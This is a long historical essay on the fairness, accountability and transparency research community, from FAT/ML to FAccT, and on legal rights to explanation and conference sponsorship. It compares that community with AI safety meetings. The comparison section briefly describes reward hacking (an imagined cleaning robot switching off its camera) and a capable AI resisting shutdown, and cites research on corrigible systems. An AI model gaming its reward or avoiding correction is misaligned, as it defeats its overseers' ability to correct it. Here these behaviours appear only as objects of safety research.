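The department must not be able to rearrange the applications once it knows the seed, or it could put a favoured applicant in a winning place. The department could also add invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues admitted that it is harder to prove that this has not happened, and suggested borrowing methods from research on secure electronic voting.

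### What the proofs leave open

Cathy O'Neil, who heard the talk in Montreal, pointed out the system's main limit on her blog, mathbabe. She wrote that it addressed whether an institution had used the same algorithm for everyone, which lawyers call "procedural fairness", but not whether the algorithm itself was fair. Kroll and colleagues agreed that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

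In the visa lottery, Congress has already set the rule and people mainly suspect favouritism, so a proof that officials followed the rule would answer most of the complaint. Such a proof would have done little to resolve the dispute over COMPAS. Even if Northpointe had proved that it scored every defendant with the same formula, ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates would have been just as strong.

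The proofs can also show that the rule has some properties, for instance that an applicant's credit score would stay the same if the lender reversed the applicant's recorded sex. But a rule with this property can still rely on other information that stands in for sex. When software learns the rule from data, policymakers first have to specify which property they want the agency to prove, so they again have to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness.

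A proof that a lender applied its rule to a record does not show that the record is accurate. The techniques can also be inefficient for some uses, and designers have to include them from the start because adding them later cannot fix a badly designed system.

### The Principles for Accountable Algorithms

The other proposal relied on disclosure and good practice. Thirteen authors drafted the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, on 17–22 July 2016, and FAT/ML hosted the document on its website. The seminar report, *Data, Responsibly* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016), includes the draft and lists all thirteen among the 39 participants.

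The draft had seven principles. The drafters later dropped privacy and human experimentation, which they thought others had covered well, and renamed "error and uncertainty" as "accuracy". Nicholas Diakopoulos and Sorelle Friedler presented the remaining five to a wider audience in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* on 17 November 2016, the day before the New York workshop (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016).

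| Principle | What developers should do | A suggested step |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Offer people redress and name someone who must fix problems promptly | Plan how to retire the system |
| Explainability | Explain decisions and the data behind them in non-technical terms | Consider a model that people can interpret directly |
| Accuracy | Identify and record sources of error and uncertainty | Check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate |
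| Auditability | Let outsiders probe and review the system | Allow researchers to run automated audits under the terms of service |
| Fairness | Avoid discriminatory or unjust effects across groups | Talk to people who know the social setting where the system will run |

Developers would write a social impact statement that answers questions about each principle. They would draft it at the design stage, revise it before and after launch, and publish it at launch. Revising it after launch is useful because some effects, such as the supervisors' overrides at the Allegheny hotline, appear only once people use a system.

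The terms in the principles are deliberately loose, so a developer can hardly fail to meet them. The fictional lender could cite predictive parity and conclude that its system has no unjust effects. The principles also carried no legal penalty. In an extract reproduced by The Living Library, Diakopoulos and Friedler explained that by "responsibility" they meant redress, public dialogue and someone inside the organisation with authority to make changes, not legal responsibility.

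### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union had meanwhile adopted a binding law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the relevant parts:

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.
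- Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information when they obtain personal data.
- Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are introductory passages that help judges interpret a law but do not create rights on their own.

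According to a reading list by Srinivasan, Young and Verhulst, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created a "right to explanation", which let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They pointed out that the word "explanation" appeared only in the recital, and that organisations have to give much of the information required by the articles before they make any decision. On this reading, a bank has to give its customers a general description of its system but does not have to explain why it refused a particular customer.

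Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right to explanation in a paper that also has a one-page entry in the proceedings of the first FAT* conference, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be neatly separated from explaining a decision, since someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it made a particular decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also found a right to explanation, or "legibility", according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

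Other scholars doubted that the right would be useful even if it existed. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who spoke at the Halifax workshop, wrote in 2017 that it was probably not the remedy people were looking for. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, so many decisions fall outside it. A bank might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), written around 2019, called a similar provision in an earlier European directive a "dead letter" and said it was plausible that Article 22 would also see little use.

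### The law in 2025 and 2026

That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as a law firm's briefing on Mondaq explains (*how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). A lender therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by buying the score from someone else.

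An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data was used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the explanation might meet this requirement by stating how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval.

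The ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's position, because the court based the explanation on "meaningful information" and linked it to the customer's ability to challenge the decision. It also supports Kroll and colleagues' doubts about publishing code. But their scheme would not satisfy the court either, since a company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed its rule without telling the customer anything about how the rule works.

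If a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to many "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, when a decision based on their output has legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that are not fully automated.

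In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, start only on 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so the right in Article 86 may be difficult to use. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

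A right to explanation has a limit much like the one O'Neil saw in the cryptographic scheme. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should demand justification rather than explanation. A loan applicant may understand that the lender refused her because of her postcode without learning whether that is an acceptable reason.

### Adoption and effects

The right to explanation has advanced furthest, since a court ruling now supports it. But the Austrian customer who won a final judgment against Dun & Bradstreet had to return to court to enforce it, because it was unclear what the company had to disclose. Few refused applicants will go to that trouble over €10 a month.

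The cryptographic scheme has led to further designs. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently with them. The paper found that the cryptography runs efficiently, but a court also needs a reason to adopt it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules are secret too. The State Department is not known to have rebuilt its visa lottery with this kind of cryptography.

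The Principles became a reference for other researchers. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) cites them among the standards for judging algorithms, though it is a satire in which engineers try to bring fairness, accountability and transparency to a system that turns old people into food. The OECD lists the Principles in its catalogue of AI tools but records no use cases. This is only weak evidence that nobody used them, because developers would have little reason to report using them to the OECD.

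Professional and legal bodies took up similar ideas. In January 2017, the ACM's US policy council (USACM) issued its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, which was still being used as testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2022. The AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, much like a social impact statement before launch, though this does not show that the EU borrowed the idea from the Principles. The duty has been postponed to December 2027, so it is too early to judge whether compulsory statements prevent harm.

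## The move to a standalone conference in 2018

The deadline to register papers for the first FAT* conference was 29 September 2017, about six weeks after the Halifax workshop. Many people from the workshop ran the conference. According to the committee list on FAccT's website, Solon Barocas was general chair, and Sorelle Friedler ran the programme committee with Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. All seven researchers who organised FAT/ML in 2015 except Moritz Hardt appear in the committee list or the programme. Michael Ekstrand and Amit Sharma, who had started the workshop on recommender systems, were also involved.

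FAT/ML's papers, though, had been four pages long and non-archival. In its first call for papers, FAT* asked for eight to ten pages and offered publication in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. The conference accepted 17 papers. A year later Ekstrand, in *CFP*, gave the acceptance rate as 25 percent. That rate implies about 70 submissions and is roughly as selective as the main track of NIPS in 2014. Selective, archival publication mattered for careers because computer scientists often treat a conference paper as the final publication of their work.

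The organisers also accepted non-archival submissions, for which the proceedings would include only an abstract, because lawyers and social scientists usually need to publish in journals. Reviewers applied the same standard to archival and non-archival submissions and did not know which they were reading. Selbst and Powles probably chose the non-archival option, which would explain their one-page entry.

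The call also stated that the committee would judge a study's ethics as well as its technical quality. This mattered in practice because the community ran experiments on live websites, sometimes without the owner's knowledge.

FAccT said in a press release on 30 January 2018 that it expected more than 450 people at New York University's law school. Ekstrand later reported that the meeting sold out, with 450 attendees from universities, industry and public policy.

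The asterisk in the name is a wildcard, a character that stands for any text in a computer search, as Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*. "FAT*" could therefore cover FAT/ML, FATREC and whatever came next. On its home page, FAccT gave its subject as "socio-technical systems", meaning software together with the people, institutions and rules around it. That description covers a paper on whether courts should use risk scores to predict crime at all, which would have been an odd fit for a machine learning workshop.

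### Law and social science in the programme

Authors assigned their papers to one or more of six topics, each with its own chairs. Most were branches of computing, but one was "Law, Policy, and Social Science", chaired by danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and the Data & Society Research Institute, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. The 46-member programme committee included several other lawyers, among them Andrew Selbst and Sandra Wachter, who had taken opposite sides on the right to explanation.

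Computer scientists still held most of the positions. Only about three of the 20 listed chairs worked in law, and two of those handled local arrangements, although Benthall wrote that "many of the committee chairs are law professors". At least four of the 17 papers were mainly about law, philosophy or policy, including Reuben Binns's on what machine learning could take from political philosophy.

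The organisers did more to mix the fields in the rest of the programme. According to the schedule on FAccT's website, a lawyer, Jason Schultz, responded to the opening keynote by the technologist Latanya Sweeney. On the second day the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork responded to Deborah Hellman, a law professor who spoke on what discrimination is and when it is wrong. There were also six tutorials, in three strands that ran at the same time:

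| Strand | 3 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on | Gender stereotypes in software that represents words as numbers | Auditing black-box models |
| Translating to computer science | Pre-trial detention | Software for selecting employees |
| Translating to social science | 21 definitions of fairness | A shared vocabulary for research and practice |

In one of the two "translating" strands, Arvind Narayanan explained the mathematics of fairness to social scientists. In the other, the speakers in a tutorial on detention explained to computer scientists what happens to the people in their data. They were Elizabeth Bender, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society; Kristian Lum, a statistician; and Terrence Wilkerson, whom the programme lists only as an "entrepreneur". Wilkerson was probably there because he had been detained before trial himself, though neither the programme nor the notice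 from HRDAG confirms it.

The abstract of *Understanding the context and consequences of pre-trial detention*, by Bender, Lum and Wilkerson, started from ProPublica's article on COMPAS and the debate it set off about fair predictions. Defence lawyers and former detainees know what a few weeks in jail can do to someone's job or family, which a programmer can't learn from a false positive rate.

The two best paper prizes also reflected the mixture. One went to Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson's theoretical paper on how much accuracy is lost in making a classifier fair. The other went to the study of the Allegheny child welfare hotline, and Friedler praised that study for combining statistics with social context.

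### Why the workshops ended

The organisers did not explain in any of their announcements why FAT/ML stopped after Stockholm. The FAT/ML call for 2018, issued when the conference already existed, contains no hint that the fifth workshop would be the last. That year the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop on ethics wrote that they and "the FATML organizers" had more than two days' worth of material and would like to hold both workshops. So after FAT* had begun, someone was still planning another FAT/ML meeting for December 2018.

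The most likely explanation is that the conference had made the workshop less necessary. The same small group of volunteers would have had to run both, and researchers with a finished paper now had a better place to send it. But the conference accepted work that had appeared at workshops, so the two could have continued side by side, with FAT/ML as a place for early ideas. NeurIPS may have turned down the workshop proposal.

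### Benthall's critique

Sebastian Benthall, a research scientist at New York University who was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, thought the first meeting was a success but that it avoided the hardest questions.

Benthall objected to what he called the "mathematization of ethics", turning moral demands and the trade-offs between them into formulas, and used Menon and Williamson's paper as his example. He recalled Hannah Arendt's worry that scientists who speak in mathematics put themselves beyond the reach of democratic politics. He argued that because the definitions of fairness conflict, choosing between them is a political question with no compelling scientific answer.

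Many people at the conference would have agreed with the last point, which Narayanan made in his tutorial. Benthall's argument also relied on the impossibility theorems, so in this case the mathematics had exposed a political choice. The danger he described is more serious once engineers have picked a formula that the people it affects cannot read.

Benthall's second complaint was that few papers criticised large technology companies directly, and that many looked at software used by local governments instead. The programme only partly supports him. Three papers dealt with government systems: the Allegheny hotline, predictive policing and risk scores in criminal justice. At least three others dealt with big companies' products. One examined how advertisers could discriminate on Facebook, another, by the researchers who had tested Google's job advertisements, covered the legal side of discrimination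 in online advertising, and the third was *Gender Shades*.

This count does not refute his underlying argument. He held that companies respond mainly to profit, regulation and consumers, so they would have reasons to be unfair even if engineers could make the software fair. Papers on a company's advertisements or error rates do not address this argument. Studies of how firms make money and who can restrain them would, but judging by their titles, few papers at the first meeting covered these subjects.

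The third complaint concerned the talk on *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru proudly reported that some of the companies had improved their software in response. Part of the audience saw this as a victory, but according to Benthall others "found it difficult to celebrate" a better tool for automated surveillance. He thought the speakers might have been helping the forces they opposed.

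One reply is that the audit did not cover software that identifies people, and that mistakes by the programs it did cover can do harm. An audit also gives opponents of face analysis evidence, but that evidence no longer applies once the company fixes the errors, and anyone who objected only to unequal accuracy then has no argument. Benthall was right that whether the technology is accurate and whether it should be allowed at all are separate questions. The conference did take up the second question, in a 2020 session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", which was prompted partly by calls to suspend facial recognition, according to an attendee's report, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*.

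Benthall summed up the first meeting as well-intentioned people looking for "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems. He suggested adding a J, for justice, to the name.

### Money from technology companies

The press release named five funders: the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. The organisers described the money as grants and unrestricted gifts but did not publish the amounts. The programme included the paper on Facebook's advertising even though the company was a funder. This is somewhat reassuring, though we cannot tell from the programme which studies researchers decided not to attempt.

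Young, Katell and Krafft made the fullest attack on these arrangements in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). They argued that companies take part to certify their own commitment to ethics, and that the conference in turn neglects the people whom algorithms harm most. They drew on the history of medicine, in which tobacco companies paid for research on heredity and cancer. The research was not false, but it gave the companies' lawyers other causes of cancer to point to. Reviews of drug trials have also found that company-funded studies more often favour the funder, even when the methods are sound, partly because companies choose which results to publish.

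Their main example from FAccT was a 2021 paper about pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Christo Wilson, who had co-chaired the first programme committee, led an audit of the software with colleagues at Northeastern. Pymetrics paid the research team, and four of the paper's eight authors were company employees, including the chief executive. The company gave the researchers its source code, and they agreed to test only criteria it had set.

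The argument for such an arrangement is that outsiders almost never see source code. However, a company can choose criteria it expects to meet, and readers may mistake a narrow pass for a general one. Young and colleagues are persuasive about this risk, but one paper cannot establish how often it has distorted research at FAccT.

In 2021 a group of members complained that authors did not have to disclose their funding and that employees of audited firms were co-writing the audits. Young and colleagues also pointed to Google's attempt to suppress a paper by Gebru and others that criticized the company's business. FAccT published the paper in 2021.

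The conference's executive committee asked Barocas and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt to review the policy on sponsors. Their report, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), includes the budget for 2022. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of what the conference spent, and 71 percent of the sponsorship money came from companies. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each.

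That year the steering committee, an advisory body of about 70 people, had voted to reject money from Google and Meta. But it accepted DeepMind as a sponsor, even though DeepMind had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledged that such votes may punish companies for recent bad publicity while accepting similar ones. They still advised against detailed criteria, partly because a sponsor that passed a formal test could use the result to claim legitimacy.

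Without corporate money, registration fees would not cover even the conference's essential costs. The fees brought in $187,000, and Barocas and Hildebrandt put the cost of the bare essentials at $386,500. But the items they name add up to $336,500 in their table, so the gap was about $150,000 rather than the nearly $200,000 they reported. The conference also spent $270,000 on travel and accessibility grants, a scholars' programme and a community keynote. If it refused corporate sponsors and cut this spending, it would lose some of the activists and poorer scholars whom Young and colleagues wanted to attend.

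Foundation funding also has drawbacks. Many foundations got their wealth from industry and invest in the same technology companies, and a grant to an academic conference might otherwise go to a campaign group. Barocas and Hildebrandt compared sponsorship to a tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems under discussion. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the conference, because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, can stop paying whenever they like.

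Eighteen of the 72 members of the steering committee, which decided the policy, were connected to companies that often sponsor the conference, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas also worked at Microsoft, and the review states that he is "himself conflicted".

The conference adopted a good part of the advice. The by-laws amended that October (FAccT, 2023) require steering committee members to disclose their funding, as executive committee members had done since FAccT (2022) published their statements. The executive committee cannot appoint anyone from a company while another member works for one. The organisers must publish what each sponsor gives and should aim to take no more than 20 percent of sponsorship from any single source. But the by-laws don't limit industry's total share, so five companies could still provide all the sponsorship.

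Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees and cannot choose how the conference spends their money. For $75,000 they get eight free places, their logo at the venue and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Two objections from steering committee members force a vote on a sponsor.

For 2022, FAccT required authors to include a simple statement of funding. A year later, it also required them to describe the role each employer, funder or sponsor played in designing the study, interpreting the data and approving the manuscript.

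These measures deal well with direct interference, but they would not have prevented the pymetrics paper, which already named its company authors. The executive committee had limited the review to sponsorship of the conference, leaving out corporate funding of research, although the strongest evidence from medicine concerned such funding. Rules about logos or budgets also cannot stop a doctoral student from avoiding a topic because she hopes to work at Google.

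### From FAT* to FAccT

The conference joined the ACM in January 2019 and met in Atlanta. That meeting had eight tracks, including one for empirical studies and one for "Law, Policy, and Humanistic/Critical Analysis". Shin (2019), who also attended in 2018, found the field "more mature" at the second conference. He recalled that many talks at the first had concentrated on showing examples of biased machine learning.

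The January 2020 conference in Barcelona added one track for social science and the humanities and another for law. In a mailing list post, *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, a member of the new social science committee attributed the change to critical scholars' argument that fairness takes more than "a computational tweak". The organisers also added sessions called CRAFT for criticism of the field itself, and opened them to activists and others outside universities. Mixing disciplines remained difficult. Speakers had eight minutes each, and some computer scientists filled their slides with equations.

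According to Veale, in *ACM FAT\* 2020 Barcelona, Full Call for Papers*, the organisers had announced at the 2019 meeting that the name would change. FAccT says in its FAQ that the change was meant "to support greater inclusion" and that choosing the new name took a year and involved the community. It doesn't say what was wrong with the old name, but the obvious objection is that "fat" is also an insult. The by-laws date the change to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting began, while the website puts it immediately afterwards.

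The conference that began as FAT* held its ninth meeting in Montréal, the city of the first workshop, from 25 to 28 June 2026. FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before. The conference accepted 325 of them, or 33 percent, compared with 17 papers in 2018. It had 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who oversee the reviews, but the organisers wanted more.

They had issued the call for papers in mid-October 2025, with a deadline of 13 January. For the first time, authors could revise promising but flawed papers within about three weeks and resubmit them. Of the 304 papers in this group, 216 were accepted. Authors also had to state how they had used generative AI. The ACM's rules at the time prohibited them from having a language model write their text, though they could use one to correct grammar if they acknowledged it. Some reviewers suspected undisclosed use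 and spent their time enforcing the rule instead of discussing the research.

In 2018, most of the conference's topics were branches of computing. By 2026, it sorted papers into six areas that cut across disciplines. The largest, the evaluation of systems, had 115 of the 325 accepted papers. "Power and practice", the area closest to what Benthall had found missing, had 40, and law and policy had 30.

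## Venues, agendas and tone compared with long-term safety meetings

On 2 January 2015, three weeks after the first FAT/ML workshop, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI". The organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Two years later it held a second, larger meeting at Asilomar, California. This section compares the safety researchers' programmes, letters and research agendas with FAT/ML's calls for papers.

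### Invitations and money

Anyone could submit a paper to FAT/ML, and in 2018 the reviewers did not know who had written the papers. FLI chose who attended its Puerto Rico meeting, which Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, called a "private conference". He ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which helped to support the meeting. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, FLI did not make the meeting public until it was over, so a fairness researcher who had been in Montreal could hardly have asked to attend.

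The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference and shared nobody's remarks without permission so that people would speak candidly, according to its conference page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The guests included Elon Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they might have said less in front of reporters. FLI was more open about its Asilomar conference, publishing the schedule and, with the speakers' approval, most of the talks in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017).

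FLI lists 79 people for its Puerto Rico meeting and more than 150 for Asilomar. None of the seven researchers who organised FAT/ML in 2015 is on either list. The lists don't show whether FLI invited any of them.

Meetings outside the safety field could also be private. The AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, in New York, brought together 100 experts for a private day on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, followed by a public evening. AI Now studies the present social effects of AI, so its subject was much closer to FAT/ML's than to FLI's.

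The two communities had different funders. FLI, CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the Puerto Rico meeting. Tallinn, Musk, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and a research centre sponsored Asilomar. Tallinn and Musk also spoke at both meetings. FAT/ML's calls list no funders, but FAT* later took money from foundations and technology companies. Both communities therefore came to rely on fortunes made in technology, but the safety meetings depended mainly on a few donors who shared the organisers' worries, while some of FAT*'s sponsors sold the kind of system its researchers criticised.

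### Law and ethics on the safety agenda

The safety meetings also covered law and social questions. Of the four main sessions in Puerto Rico, one dealt with economics, one with law and ethics, and two with human-level AI and what might follow it. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre whose staff attended, described a mix of AI researchers, lawyers and economists who discussed both short-term and long-term issues.

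The lawyers in Puerto Rico had different questions from those in Montreal, though. Their session was about who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong. The programme gave the example of self-driving cars, whose makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks if the cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads. The session also covered military and financial systems.

After the meeting, FLI published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January and counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Over 8,000 people eventually signed. An attached paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the details and came out in a magazine in 2015. Stuart Russell is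 a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

The paper has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half covers economics, then law and ethics, then four kinds of technical work:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets them does not also do something unwanted
- Security: keeping out people who want to tamper with it
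- Control: letting people correct the system once it is running

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why the first is not enough. If its designers require it to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can meet that wrong requirement perfectly by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might outperform people at most mental tasks. Control becomes harder because a capable system has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from finishing its task. Russell and his co-authors wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.

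Under law and ethics, Russell and colleagues listed liability for self-driving cars, the moral choices such cars face, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists. They mentioned race, class and gender once, in a sentence about who might lose income as machines take over jobs. They did not list discrimination by software that decides on loans or parole, although the White House had warned of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions" eight months earlier. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who later co-chaired the law track at the first FAT* conference, commented on their draft. They stressed that their examples were not exhaustive, so the omission is evidence of what they thought of first, not that they considered discrimination unimportant.

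Similarly, most of the grant projects that the Future of Life Institute describes in its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) were technical, but Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons and Wendell Wallach brought computer scientists and social scientists together.

The gap had narrowed by the Asilomar meeting. The question for the last morning included how to make algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient". Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, sat on the law panel. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union was on the policy panel, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded AI Now with Crawford, is in the group photograph. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles that resulted from the meeting would have suited a FAT/ML workshop. Under this principle, any automated system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent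 person in authority can audit.

### What *Concrete Problems* says about fairness

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to turn the safety of AI into an ordinary research subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

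- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for finding no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask somebody about every object on the floor, but it should not throw away a phone.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

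Side effects are harder to prevent than they look. The designers might penalise the robot for any change to the room since the start, but then it would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. They would do better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That comparison can fail when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing may then be the most dangerous choice.

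*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, mentions fairness in two places. In the introduction, they include it among the concerns that AI has raised and write, "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", before turning to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", they give one line to the question of how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate. Its six references include both the 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini and *Fairness Through Awareness*, and probably also the paper that the MPI-SWS group had presented at FAT/ML in Lille.

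Transparency also gets one line, on how to understand what complicated systems are doing. Its four references all concern making the inner workings of neural networks visible, and Chris Olah, one of the six authors, wrote or co-wrote two of them. FAT/ML's organisers also wanted this kind of transparency, which serves engineers, but they wanted explanations for the people affected as well. The list has no entry for accountability.

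"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that research on fairness and other related topics had "both urgency and great promise", and expected it to overlap fruitfully with the paper's own topics. It left that research to others, which looks more like a division of labour than a quarrel.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with machines that run industrial processes. But COMPAS, the subject of a ProPublica investigation published a month earlier, only makes recommendations to people, as do PredPol and the Allegheny hotline's tool. Anyone who accepted the paper's assumption would have looked for danger mostly in systems other than those FAT/ML studied.

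*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tested the framework by matching three of the five problems with real cases, focusing particularly on what the original definitions leave out.

### The documents side by side

| | FAT/ML, 2014–2018 | FLI meetings and priorities, 2015–2017 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Mostly machine learning and data mining conferences | FLI | None (a paper) |
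| Admission | Open call | FLI's choice of guests | None |
| Funders | None named in the calls | Tallinn, Musk and other donors | Employers; an FLI grant for one author |
| Fields | Computing, law, policy | AI, economics, law, philosophy, physics | Machine learning |
| Problems | Discrimination, secrecy | Lost jobs, liability, weapons, loss of control | Accidents |
| Who is harmed, and when | Disadvantaged groups, now | Workers and road users soon, humanity later | People near a machine, now or soon |
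| Remedies | Definitions of fairness, tests, explanations | Proofs, human control, policy research | Better objectives and training, experiments |

The two camps differ most in the row on harm. Hardt and Barocas could point to groups that automated decisions might already be treating worse than others, while Russell and colleagues were concerned about harm to everybody at an uncertain date. The rows on fields and remedies differ less than the camps' reputations would suggest.

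### Similar problems under different names

Some of the technical problems are also similar. Borrowers who game a lender's published signals, as Hardt and Barocas feared in 2014, resemble the robot that switches off its camera. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In lending, people do the gaming, and one suggestion at FAT/ML was to use signals that are costly for them to fake. A cost deters a robot only if its designers have made it count in the reward.

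FAT/ML's 2018 call for papers also asked how to manage the harm that "algorithmic experimentation and exploration" might do to individuals. A lender that approves a few applicants at random to find out who repays will learn something, but some of those people will take on debts they cannot afford. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues had the same worry about a cleaning robot that might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop.

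The closest resemblance, and the most instructive difference, is in distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment in which researchers train a speech system on standard recordings and then see whether it knows how unreliable it is on noisy or accented speech. Here is an invented version with numbers. In the training recordings 90 percent of the speakers have a standard accent and 10 percent have a regional one. The system gets 2 percent of words wrong for the first group and 30 percent for the second, so its average error rate is

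0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The company then sells it in a city where half of the people have the regional accent. The error rate there will be

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

Engineers can estimate this in advance by giving each recording a weight equal to its group's share in the new city divided by that group's share in the training data. A standard recording counts for 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a regional one for 0.5/0.1, or 5. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the estimate becomes unreliable when the two settings differ a lot, because a handful of recordings then carry most of the weight. They also noted that the method assumes the same sounds stand for the same words in both places, which nobody can check without labelled recordings from the new city.

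Suppose the company never sells the system anywhere new. The average error rate stays at the promised 4.8 percent, and a safety researcher has no distributional shift to worry about. But the system still gets 30 percent of the words wrong for speakers with the regional accent. A company could solve distributional shift completely and still have a fairness problem because, as Hanna Wallach pointed out in Montreal, averages can hide a minority.

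### Two bodies that separated the subjects

The White House divided these topics among five public workshops on AI that it co-hosted between May and July 2016. They covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic impacts in New York, at AI Now's symposium. These events were far more open than FLI's. The Seattle workshop was free to anyone who registered, according to the Tech Policy Lab (2016) at the University of Washington, and more than 2,000 people attended the public events in person.

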